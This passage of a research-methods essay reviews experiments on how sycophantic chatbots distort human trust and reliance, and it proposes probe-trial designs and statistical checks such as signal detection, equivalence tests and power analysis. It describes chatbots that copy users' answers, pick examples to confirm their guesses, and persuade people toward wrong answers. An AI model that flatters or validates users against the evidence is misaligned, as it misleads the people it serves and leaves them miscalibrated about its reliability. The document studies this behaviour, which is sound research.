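| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| What a 70% belief should become after agreement | 90% | 78% | 70% |

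The last two rows show how much a chatbot's agreement with one answer should raise Ines's confidence in it. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the chatbot agrees when Ines is right, divided by the chance that it agrees when she is wrong. The independent chatbot agrees with 80% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones, so the ratio is 4. As in the earlier example, its agreement should raise her confidence in an answer from 70% to 90%.

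The copying chatbot endorses 90% of her right answers (all of the half it copies and 80% of the rest) and 60% of her wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.5. Its agreement therefore raises the odds that she is right from 2.33 (70 to 30) to 3.5, a probability of 78%. If she becomes 90% sure, as she would with an independent adviser, she is 12 points too confident.

Contradictions keep their full value. The copying chatbot contradicts Ines only when it has worked out the answer itself, so its contradictions are as reliable as the independent chatbot's. A contradiction from either chatbot should lower her belief from 70% to 37%, but the copying chatbot contradicts her half as often.

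### Do people really use agreement this way?

Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with a task where people can't easily tell whether they are right. In their second experiment, 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded human voice, and gave a final answer. The software checked whether a participant's first answer was right before choosing the advice, so the researchers could set accuracy and agreement separately. Each adviser was right about 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

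Without this feedback, participants' trust ratings followed how often an adviser agreed with them, with no detectable effect of accuracy. The result was similar when trust was measured only by asking how accurate each adviser was. One adviser endorsed about 83% of participants' wrong answers but only 79% of their right ones, so its agreement was very slight evidence that they were wrong and should have made them a little less confident.

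Participants' behavior tracked advisers' accuracy somewhat better than their ratings did. Accurate advisers shifted participants' confidence more, even without feedback, although agreement had the larger effect. Pescetelli and Yeung think people recognize accurate advisers by giving more weight to agreement on questions where they feel sure. People are usually right on these questions, so an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong.

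This way of judging advisers can also mislead people. A third experiment compared three advisers with the same accuracy and the same overall agreement rate. Without feedback, participants gave the highest trust ratings to the adviser that agreed mostly when they were confident. With feedback, they gave that adviser the lowest ratings. The reversal was significant, though some of the individual comparisons weren't. A chatbot that gives in to confident users and corrects only hesitant ones might gain trust in the same way.

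It isn't clear that agreement has the same effect when the adviser is a machine. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had people predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. For the first 15 cases, participants answered, saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their answer. Ten of these cases were hard, and on those the algorithm agreed with participants nine times, five times or once, depending on their group. The researchers controlled this by switching between two equally accurate models. All participants then received advice from the same model on 15 new cases. The researchers excluded 369 of the 862 participants for failing attention checks, leaving 493.

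People who had experienced more agreement didn't consistently rely on the algorithm more. Without feedback, there were signs that moderate agreement led to more reliance than low agreement, but high agreement had no clear effect. When people got no feedback, agreement also made them more confident in their own ability to predict. Their confidence at the end of the first phase was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale after moderate agreement than after low agreement, and perhaps another 0.17 higher after high agreement. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. So an agreeable chatbot might make people overconfident in themselves without making them more willing to follow it.

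The effect on reliance may have been so weak because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement only on cases where people tend to be unsure, which is where people can learn least about an adviser from agreement. They also told participants that the algorithm was well calibrated. They report that Lu and Yin (2021), whose experiments focused on cases where people were confident, did find that people use agreement as a proxy for reliability.

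People may also be persuaded by agreement that doesn't involve their own opinion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice on used-car prices from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Participants followed the combined advice more often when they could see that the assessment from the photographs agreed with the one from the specifications. But the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed.

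### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

A chatbot can also echo a user's opinion by choosing examples that fit it. Batista and Griffiths designed their number-rule experiment around this possibility. Suppose Ines has seen 2-4-6 and is 60% sure that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". The alternative is "any three even numbers", under which only one example in ten would go up by two. The chatbot shows her 8-10-12. If it drew this example at random from those that fit the real rule, she should become 94% sure, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.94. If the chatbot chose the example to fit her guess, she should stay at 60% because she has learned nothing about the rule.

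Batista and Griffiths prove that rational people who don't know the chatbot is choosing examples to fit their guesses will, on average, get no closer to the truth. Suppose 100 people have the same beliefs as Ines, and 60 guess the first rule and 40 the second. All 60 in the first group and four in the second see numbers that go up by two, and become 94% sure of the first rule. The other 36 see an example that rules it out. Average belief in the first rule is still 64 × 0.94 / 100, or 60%, but 64 people are now much surer of a rule that is wrong.

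The results of the experiment broadly fit this account. Every participant saw only examples that satisfied the real rule (three even numbers).

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a preset list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

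A fifth chatbot was instructed to validate people enthusiastically but could choose its own examples, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. Confidence rose in only two of the groups in the table, the two that found the rule least often. Contradicting people seems to have helped them less than ignoring their guesses did.

The uneven dropout matters less than it might seem. In the preset-list group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fit their guesses. Even if a similar share of the preset-list group gave no final guess, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of that group would still have found the rule. A bigger limitation here is that the researchers didn't measure trust or reliance. People behaved as if the examples were independent evidence, but we don't know whether they came to trust the chatbot more or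 would have followed it on a new problem.

### An experiment with probe trials

To test whether agreement distorts trust, a researcher can randomly give people different histories with a chatbot and then present everyone with the same advice. With tax questions, this could work as follows:

1. Participants answer 70 yes-or-no questions alone and rate their confidence in each answer.
2. They discuss 40 of these with a chatbot. For one group, it is independent and right 80% of the time. For the other, it copies the participant's answer on a random half of the questions and answers the rest as the independent chatbot would.
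3. They estimate how many of 100 similar questions the chatbot would get right, first overall and then separately for cases where it agrees and disagrees with them.
4. Both groups get eight probe trials, in which scripted advice contradicts their initial answer. The advice is correct on four and wrong on four. They then give a final answer.

This combination of chatbots makes the results easier to interpret because nothing in the copying chatbot's record would justify trusting it more or following its contradictions more often. If participants are right 70% of the time, the copying chatbot is less accurate than the independent one (75% against 80%), and each is right in 63% of the cases where it contradicts the user. Making the two chatbots equally accurate overall would give participants good reason to take the copying chatbot's objections more seriously, since an independent chatbot with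 75% accuracy would be right in only 56% of its contradictions.

The estimates in step 3 show calibration directly. If participants estimate the independent chatbot's accuracy at 72% and the copying chatbot's at 79%, they underestimate the first by 8 points and overestimate the second by 4. Researchers should collect these estimates before the probe trials, because a series of contradictions would change the estimates.

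On a yes-or-no question, advice that contradicts a participant is correct only if her initial answer was wrong. The researcher therefore has to choose, for each participant, four questions she got wrong and four she got right, and write two scripts per question, one for each answer. The questions differ between participants, but the two groups get the same scripts under the same rules.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) chose questions in a similar way in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, and their results show why participants' confidence matters. They estimate that people who were 50% confident in their answer switched about equally often when the chatbot's contradiction was right (83%) and when it was wrong (82%). At 90% confidence, the figures were 77% and 60%. If participants are guessing on the probe questions, neither group will be able to tell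 good advice from bad, so the experiment can't show that agreement made anyone worse at it. Participants' initial confidence should also be similar on the probes where the chatbot is right and those where it is wrong. Otherwise, people could look good at judging advice just because they are surer of their answers when they are right.

Eight objections in a row would look strange after a friendly conversation, so it makes sense to scatter the probe trials among the remaining 22 questions, on which both chatbots give the same scripted endorsement. An occasional objection wouldn't be out of character, because the copying chatbot contradicts participants on about eight of the 40 earlier questions. The endorsements can provide a second test. By the earlier calculation, a participant who is 70% sure should rise to 90% when the independent chatbot agrees but only to 78% when the copying one does.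 If both groups rise to 90%, the copying chatbot's group is overconfident.

### Poorer judgment or greater willingness

Suppose that after using the independent chatbot, people follow 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice in the probe trials. The table compares this with two possible results for people who used the copying chatbot.

| | After the independent chatbot | After the copying chatbot, result A | After the copying chatbot, result B |
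|---|---|---|---|
| Follow correct advice | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Follow wrong advice | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 1.05 | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| Criterion | 0.00 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 60% | 67.5% |

In both results, users of the copying chatbot follow more wrong advice, but for different reasons. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no judgments, separates these reasons. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing, that correct advice seems more convincing on average, and that people follow any advice above some threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart correct and wrong advice seem, in standard deviations. The criterion is where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means that people follow advice readily. The formulas are:

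sensitivity = z(correct advice followed) − z(wrong advice followed)

criterion = −½ × [z(correct advice followed) + z(wrong advice followed)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the independent chatbot, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(30%) is −0.52, so sensitivity is 1.05 after rounding and the criterion is 0. In result A, sensitivity falls to 0.59, so people are worse at telling good advice from bad and also more willing to follow it. In result B, sensitivity hardly changes, so people tell good advice from bad about as well as before but are more willing to follow it.

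Because half of the advice is correct, final accuracy is the average of the share of correct advice followed and the share of wrong advice rejected. It falls by only 2.5 points in result B, and that drop depends on the even split. If 80% of the chatbot's contradictions were correct, accuracy would be 70% after the independent chatbot, 72% in result A and 78% in result B. Greater willingness to follow advice would then help people, even with the poorer judgment in result A. Researchers should therefore report the follow rates for correct and wrong advice separately, so that readers can work out accuracy for a chatbot that is right more or less often.

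Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were very poor at telling good advice from bad. In the first experiment, 82% switched when the assistant's final argument was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that wasn't significant. These rates give a sensitivity of about −0.2 and a criterion of about −0.8, which means that people followed the advice very readily. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

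Each participant in those experiments had only one such final question. With 200 people per group and one probe trial each, the difference between the independent chatbot and result A would be about 2.2 standard errors, which is barely enough. Four correct and four wrong probes per person would raise this to about 6 if each person's answers were independent of one another, but they won't be entirely, so the real gain is smaller. People who follow all or none of one kind of advice have an infinite z-score. Researchers can avoid this by analyzing all participants in one statistical model instead of calculating sensitivity for each person.

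### How much accuracy each problem costs

Sensitivity and criterion describe people's behavior but don't show how much better they could have done. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They object to the usual practice of counting every accepted wrong recommendation as overreliance, because even an ideal decision-maker will sometimes follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

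They define a person's reliance level as how often she adopts the AI's answer when it differs from hers. They then split her loss into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. To separate them, they calculate three scores:

- The rational benchmark is the best score anyone could achieve with the available information.
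- The rational baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI and never following it.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score a rational person could achieve if she had to follow the AI as often as the participant did.

Reliance loss is the rational benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, and discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the participant's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the rational benchmark and the baseline, which is the most a person could gain by choosing case by case.

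Suppose there are 100 probe trials. In 35, the chatbot's explanation is good enough for a careful reader to see that the advice is correct. In another 35, it contains an error that a careful reader would spot. The other 30 offer no clue, and the advice is correct in half of them. A rational person follows the advice in the first 35, rejects it in the second 35 and can do either with the rest, so she gets 35 + 35 + 15, or 85%, right. Always following and never following both give 50%, so the most she can gain over either is 35 points.

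| | After the independent chatbot | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 50% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Best score at that level | 85% | 80% | 82.5% |
| Actual score | 70% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Reliance loss | 0 points (0%) | 5 points (14%) | 2.5 points (7%) |
| Discrimination loss | 15 points (43%) | 20 points (57%) | 15 points (43%) |

In result A, people follow 70 pieces of advice, so even if they chose perfectly, five would have to come from the group with visible errors. This lowers the best possible score from 85% to 80%, and they actually score 60%. Result B has the same discrimination loss as the independent chatbot, plus a small reliance loss. In all three columns of the table, people would gain far more from reading the explanations carefully than from following the chatbot less often.

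A rational person who followed every unclear piece of advice would accept 15 of the 50 wrong answers. An experimenter who defined overreliance as accepting wrong advice would say that this person overrelied in 30% of the cases where the advice was wrong, although the person couldn't have done better.

Estimating the benchmark is the hard part. This example uses an invented number of explanations with visible errors. In a real study, researchers would have to determine what a careful reader could have known, for example by having experts judge the scripted advice without looking up the answers. This is feasible with eight scripts per participant but much harder with free conversation. The definition of reliance also requires the person and the AI to disagree, so the analysis works for these probe trials but not for endorsements.

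### What happens when people learn the right answers

If people rely on agreement because they have no better evidence of accuracy, telling them the right answers should make agreement matter less. Pescetelli and Yeung found partial support for this. When participants got feedback, their trust depended mostly on accuracy, but they still placed more trust in advisers who often agreed with them than in equally accurate ones who agreed less often.

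Jones and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on feedback with chatbots. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always contradicted the participant. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong.

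| Share of participants persuaded on the fifth question | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, with feedback (123 people) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Low confidence, no feedback (128 people) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| High confidence, with feedback (106 people) | 67% | – | 21% |
| High confidence, no feedback (97 people) | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, people followed a consistently wrong assistant much less than a consistently right one. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much they followed it. The researchers ran the first two experiments at different times, but in the third they assigned feedback randomly and found the same pattern. Participants tended to follow the assistant from the beginning, so feedback mainly helped them lose trust in a bad assistant by showing them its mistakes.

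Participants sometimes followed an assistant even when they recognized that it made mistakes. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the consistently wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still followed it on the fifth question. In the second, participants without feedback could tell to some extent that the bad assistant made more errors than the good one, but they followed both about equally often.

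The study can't show whether agreement miscalibrates trust, because the assistant agreed with every participant on exactly two of the first four questions. Jones and colleagues suggest that this may have prevented people from using agreement to judge the assistant. In ordinary use, people might trust a chatbot that wrongly agrees with them more than one that correctly disagrees. The assistants also had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, and participants earned nothing for correct answers, so the absolute rates may not apply to ordinary chatbots or higher stakes.

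A researcher could combine the two approaches by randomly giving half of each group the correct answers during the 40-question history. Nobody should get feedback during the probe trials, because participants would then learn from the probes themselves. There are several informative outcomes:

- The copying chatbot gets higher reliability estimates only without feedback. People probably used agreement because they had nothing better to go on.
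- It gets higher estimates in both cases. Agreement then appeals to people even when they know how accurate the chatbot is.
- It gets similar or lower estimates in both cases. Agreement hasn't raised trust, though it may still have raised people's confidence in themselves, as in the study by Fogliato and colleagues.

Feedback also tells participants how accurate they are themselves. If Ines learns that she is right only 70% of the time, she may follow any chatbot's advice more often. In their first experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung dealt with this by telling all participants their own accuracy after each block of questions, even those who got no feedback on individual answers. Researchers could do the same here.

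Comparing feedback on every question with no feedback also leaves out most real situations. Ines will learn of some of her mistakes months later, and perhaps never learn of the others. Another group could get the correct answers to a random fifth of the questions, or get them only after the whole history. If partial feedback removes the copying chatbot's advantage, occasional audits of a chatbot's answers might help its users considerably.

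### Personal advice and other limits

This design depends on questions with known answers. If Ines describes a quarrel with a friend, nobody can say whether the chatbot is correct when it contradicts her, so sensitivity, final accuracy and the losses that Guo and colleagues define cannot be calculated.

Results from tax questions may not apply to quarrels, because people have usually thought about a quarrel for longer, care more about the outcome and have heard only one side of it. Jones and colleagues leave open whether people come to trust systems that agree with them on subjective questions.

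Part of the problem can still be tested, because some questions about personal advice have correct answers. After the chatbot sides with Ines, a researcher could ask her to estimate the chance that it would have sided with her friend if the friend had described the same quarrel. The researcher can then give the chatbot the friend's account, repeat this for many participants, and compare their estimates with how often the chatbot sides with the friend. If participants estimate 20% on average and the chatbot sides with the friend 80% of the time, they are badly mistaken about how much its agreement means, though they may still have treated their friends well.

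## Testing whether two measures really diverge

Researchers who measure several outcomes often report that two of them diverged. For instance, they might report that a warning made people trust a chatbot less without reducing its influence on them. To support a claim like this, they have to show that the two effects differ from each other, not just that one is statistically significant and the other isn't.

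### Significant next to non-significant

If a warning significantly lowers trust but not reliance, that doesn't show that it affected the two measures differently. A 2006 article states the general rule in its title, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Suppose the p-values are .005 for trust and .2 for reliance, the two values used in a statistics blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). They correspond to effects 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the effects are only 1.5 standard errors apart. The difference is also less certain than either effect alone. If the estimates come from two identical experiments, its standard error is √2 times as large, so the difference is only 1.1 standard errors from zero (p = .28).

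The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows how this matters for sycophancy. The 2,610 participants were split into four groups of about 650, and all talked to the same sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no banner, and another saw a basic label saying that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a sycophancy label, which warned only that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The fourth saw an impact label, the more detailed banner described earlier, which also mentioned harm.

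The basic label had no detectable effect on any measure. The sycophancy and impact labels lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations (SD), respectively, and each lowered both performance trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 SD. People's sense of being in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 SD, but neither drop was significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but don't reduce its influence.

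For performance trust, this contrast comes almost entirely from which effects reached statistical significance. The sycophancy label's effect was −0.11 on performance trust (p = .049) and −0.08 on feeling in the right (p = .15). These estimates differ by only 0.03, and the corresponding estimates for the impact label differ by only 0.02. Any claim of a gap therefore has to rest mainly on moral trust or on willingness to repair the conflict, the other measure of influence.

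### Is the effect too small to matter?

A non-significant result can mean that an effect is negligible or that the data are too imprecise to tell. Equivalence tests distinguish the two. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the confidence interval rules out anything that large. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) used one in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a study of how often language models give in to users' objections. Moving one instruction within the prompt made one model give in 5.1 percentage points less often, and the test supported the claim that the move made no difference to another model.

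Ibrahim and colleagues decided before the experiment that a label would count as having no meaningful benefit if the 95% confidence interval excluded a benefit of 0.15 SD or more. A benefit means that participants feel less in the right or are more willing to repair the conflict.

| | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Largest benefit in the interval | Result by the 0.15 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
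| Feeling in the right, basic label | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.06 | 0.15 | Too close to call after rounding |
| Feeling in the right, sycophancy label | −0.08 | −0.19 to +0.03 | 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Feeling in the right, impact label | −0.09 | −0.20 to +0.02 | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to repair, basic label | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.14 | 0.14 | No meaningful benefit |
| Willingness to repair, sycophancy label | +0.06 | −0.05 to +0.17 | 0.17 | Inconclusive |
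| Willingness to repair, impact label | −0.01 | −0.12 to +0.09 | 0.09 | No meaningful benefit |

Only two of the six results clearly support the claim that labels don't reduce influence. Neither explicit label passes on the measure of feeling in the right. The rule is somewhat strict, since equivalence tests usually use a narrower 90% interval. But even a 90% interval would include benefits of up to about 0.17 and 0.18 for the two explicit labels (effects of 0.08 and 0.09, each plus 1.645 standard errors of about 0.056).

 

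Ibrahim and colleagues also judged effects on perceptions and influence by different rules. An effect on perceptions counted if it was significant in the predicted direction, however small, while an effect on influence had to reach 0.15 to be meaningful. The drops of 0.11 in performance trust and objectivity therefore count as real shifts, although effects of that size on influence would not be considered meaningful. If the 0.15 threshold applied to both, only the estimates for moral trust would be clearly above it, and even their intervals include effects smaller than 0.15.

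### Testing the gap directly

The supplement describes a separate regression for each outcome, comparing each label with no label. It reports no test of whether a label changed trust more than it changed influence.

Such a test is simple when the same people answer both questions. The researcher divides each rating by its standard deviation in the unlabeled group, subtracts one from the other for each participant, and compares the average difference between groups:

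trust − feeling in the right = a + b × label

Here "label" is 1 for people who saw the label and 0 for those who didn't, and b is the difference between the two effects. For the sycophancy label and moral trust, b = −0.18 − (−0.08) = −0.10.

The precision of b depends on r, the correlation between the two ratings within a group. Each effect has a standard error of about 0.055, so the standard error of the gap is roughly 0.055 × √(2 × (1 − r)). Ibrahim and colleagues don't report r, so the table shows how many standard errors each gap would be from zero for three possible values of r. Willingness to repair is reversed, so a positive r means people who trust the chatbot more are less willing to make amends.

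| Moral trust compared with | Gap (SD) | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right, sycophancy label | 0.10 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Feeling in the right, impact label | 0.07 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Willingness to repair, sycophancy label | 0.12 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Willingness to repair, impact label | 0.17 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

A gap usually counts as significant if it is at least about 2 standard errors. The impact label probably did lower moral trust more than it raised willingness to repair. For feeling in the right, the evidence of a gap is weak unless the ratings are strongly correlated. Ibrahim and colleagues have published their anonymized data, so other researchers can run the exact test. The impact label's p-values for perceptions should also be checked, because they look too small for groups of this size. For example, the two labels' effects on performance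 trust are both −0.11, but the reported p-values are .011 and .049.

A label's effects on two measures can be compared in standard deviations, but a policymaker may care more about how much of sycophancy's effect the label undoes. In the live conversations studied by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised moral trust by 0.45 points and feeling in the right by 1.03. If both ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the sycophancy label undid about 60% of the effect on moral trust (0.18 × 1.5 / 0.45) but only 12% of the effect on feeling in the right. The second figure rises only to 28% at the favorable end of the confidence interval.

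On this scale, the evidence for a gap is much stronger, and labels look like a poor remedy even if they have some effect on influence. But the standard deviation is assumed, and Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that condemned the user. Everyone in the warning-label experiment used a sycophantic chatbot, so it can't show how much influence the labels could have removed. A fifth group with a neutral chatbot would have provided that figure.

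### Flattery that people see through

People could plausibly discount a flatterer and still be influenced. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this with human-written flattery in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they did the research, 55 students in one study received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured the students' instant and more considered reactions to the store, then asked again three days later about their attitudes and whether they intended to shop there.

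When people had time to think, they corrected for the store's obvious motive, but their initial favorable reaction remained. Jackson, summarizing the paper in *In an Age of Authenticity, Does Insincere Flattery Fit?*, writes that the two attitudes coexisted and that the initial one had more influence on what followed. According to the journal's summary, quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*, the initial reaction was more influential both after a delay and when something challenged the attitude.

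Ibrahim and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. A label may change people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while sycophancy works by making them feel understood and cared for, a feeling the labels didn't detectably change. But Chan and Sengupta's evidence concerns attitudes to a store and intentions to shop there, whereas the chatbot affected how people judged their own behavior. To test the explanation, an experimenter could ask some participants to rate the chatbot under time pressure, give others time to reflect, and ask everyone about the conflict again a few days later.

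Another experiment found the opposite pattern. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that political persuasion fell by about half when people were told that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them. The warning had no significant effect on trust in generative AI more broadly. The paper interprets this as evidence that the warning protected people specifically against persuasion, but that conclusion also needs a direct comparison of the two effects. Trust in generative AI as a whole may also be harder to change than trust in the chatbot someone has just used. Still, the result is evidence that warnings can reduce influence.

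### How many participants a claim of no difference needs

With two equal groups, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately:

d = 2.8 × √(2 / n)

Here d is the detectable difference, in standard deviations, and n is the number of people per group. Ibrahim and colleagues planned for 700 per group, which gives a d of 0.15. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* had about 50 per persona, which gives 0.56, so its finding of no significant difference between the default and sycophantic personas doesn't rule out a fairly large one. Bo and colleagues' 24 students gave two chatbots similar ratings. Each student used both, which makes a difference easier to detect, but the detectable effect is still about 0.6 standard deviations of the difference between a student's two ratings.

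Seven hundred people per group are also enough to rule out an effect of 0.15 in 80% of experiments, but only if the true effect is zero. If a label has a true benefit of 0.05, that is only 0.10 below the effect being ruled out, and the researcher needs about 1,570 people per group.

Detecting a gap between two effects takes even more people. For a gap of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.3 between the outcomes, a researcher needs about 2,200 people per group, three times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues planned for. Researchers who expect to report a gap should choose a sample large enough to detect it.

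### Noisy measures

Two measures can also seem to diverge because one of them is noisier. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Noise weakens correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that trust has a true correlation of 0.5 with both liking and reliance. The questionnaires for trust and liking each have a reliability of 0.9, but the researcher measures reliance with a single probe trial, which has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.45 between trust and liking, and 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.30 between trust and reliance. Trust therefore appears more closely related to liking than to reliance, although the true correlations are the same.

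Dividing the observed correlation of 0.30 by √(0.9 × 0.4) recovers the true figure of 0.50, but it also widens the confidence interval. With 100 participants, the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.47 before the correction and from 0.18 to 0.78 after it. Adding probe trials is a better solution.

Noise also shrinks standardized effects, multiplying them by the square root of the measure's reliability. This could explain part of the gap in the warning-label experiment, which measured feeling in the right with one question and moral trust with several. Suppose their reliabilities were 0.4 and 0.9, and the impact label had the same true effect on both. Given the observed effect of −0.16 on moral trust, we would then expect an effect of −0.11 on feeling in the right, close to the −0.09 that Ibrahim and colleagues found. For the sycophancy label, the same calculation gives −0.12, while the observed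 effect was −0.08.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for willingness to repair, which averaged three questions and changed even less. The sycophancy label also lowered the stated likelihood of returning by 0.15, although only one question measured it.

### Survey format, question order and guessing the purpose

Some people choose high numbers on every scale. If this habit accounts for 20% of the variation in each of trust and liking, it adds 0.2 to their correlation even if the two are otherwise unrelated. The habit doesn't affect reliance observed in behavior, so trust will again seem closer to liking than to reliance. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across groups, so the habit affects correlations much more than it affects differences between chatbots.

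Shared format also limits what the warning-label experiment can show about behavior. A figure caption in the paper calls feeling in the right and willingness to repair "behavioral outcomes", but participants reported both in the same questionnaire as trust, and nobody observed whether they apologized. Any gap between these outcomes and trust is therefore a gap between two kinds of survey answers.

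The order of questions can create or hide a gap between two measures. Someone who has just rated a chatbot as untrustworthy may feel that she should also doubt its verdict on her quarrel, which would hide a gap by bringing the two answers closer together. She may also have half forgotten the banner by the last few questions, which could create a gap between early and late answers. An experimenter can randomize which set of questions comes first and check whether the gap depends on the order.

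Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Suppose a banner warns Ines throughout the conversation that the chatbot may validate her even when she is wrong. If a researcher then asks how objective the chatbot was, she can easily tell which answer fits, but it is less obvious what she should say about her own conduct in a quarrel. Ratings of the chatbot could therefore fall more than ratings of her own conduct even if the banner changed neither opinion. To estimate how much of the drop this explains, a researcher could show the banner and a sample conversation to other people and ask them to predict participants' answers. If they predict a drop in trust but no change in how much participants feel they were in the right, the observed gap is weaker evidence that the banner changed people's opinions.

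### What to report

A paper that claims two outcomes diverged should include:

- each effect with its confidence interval, in the original units and in standard deviations
- the difference between the two effects, with its own confidence interval, and the correlation between the outcomes
- the smallest effect that would matter, chosen in advance and applied to both outcomes
- a separate verdict for each comparison, with "inconclusive" as one of the options
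- the number of questions or trials behind each measure, and its reliability
- the order of the questions, which outcomes are observed behavior, and what participants thought the study was about
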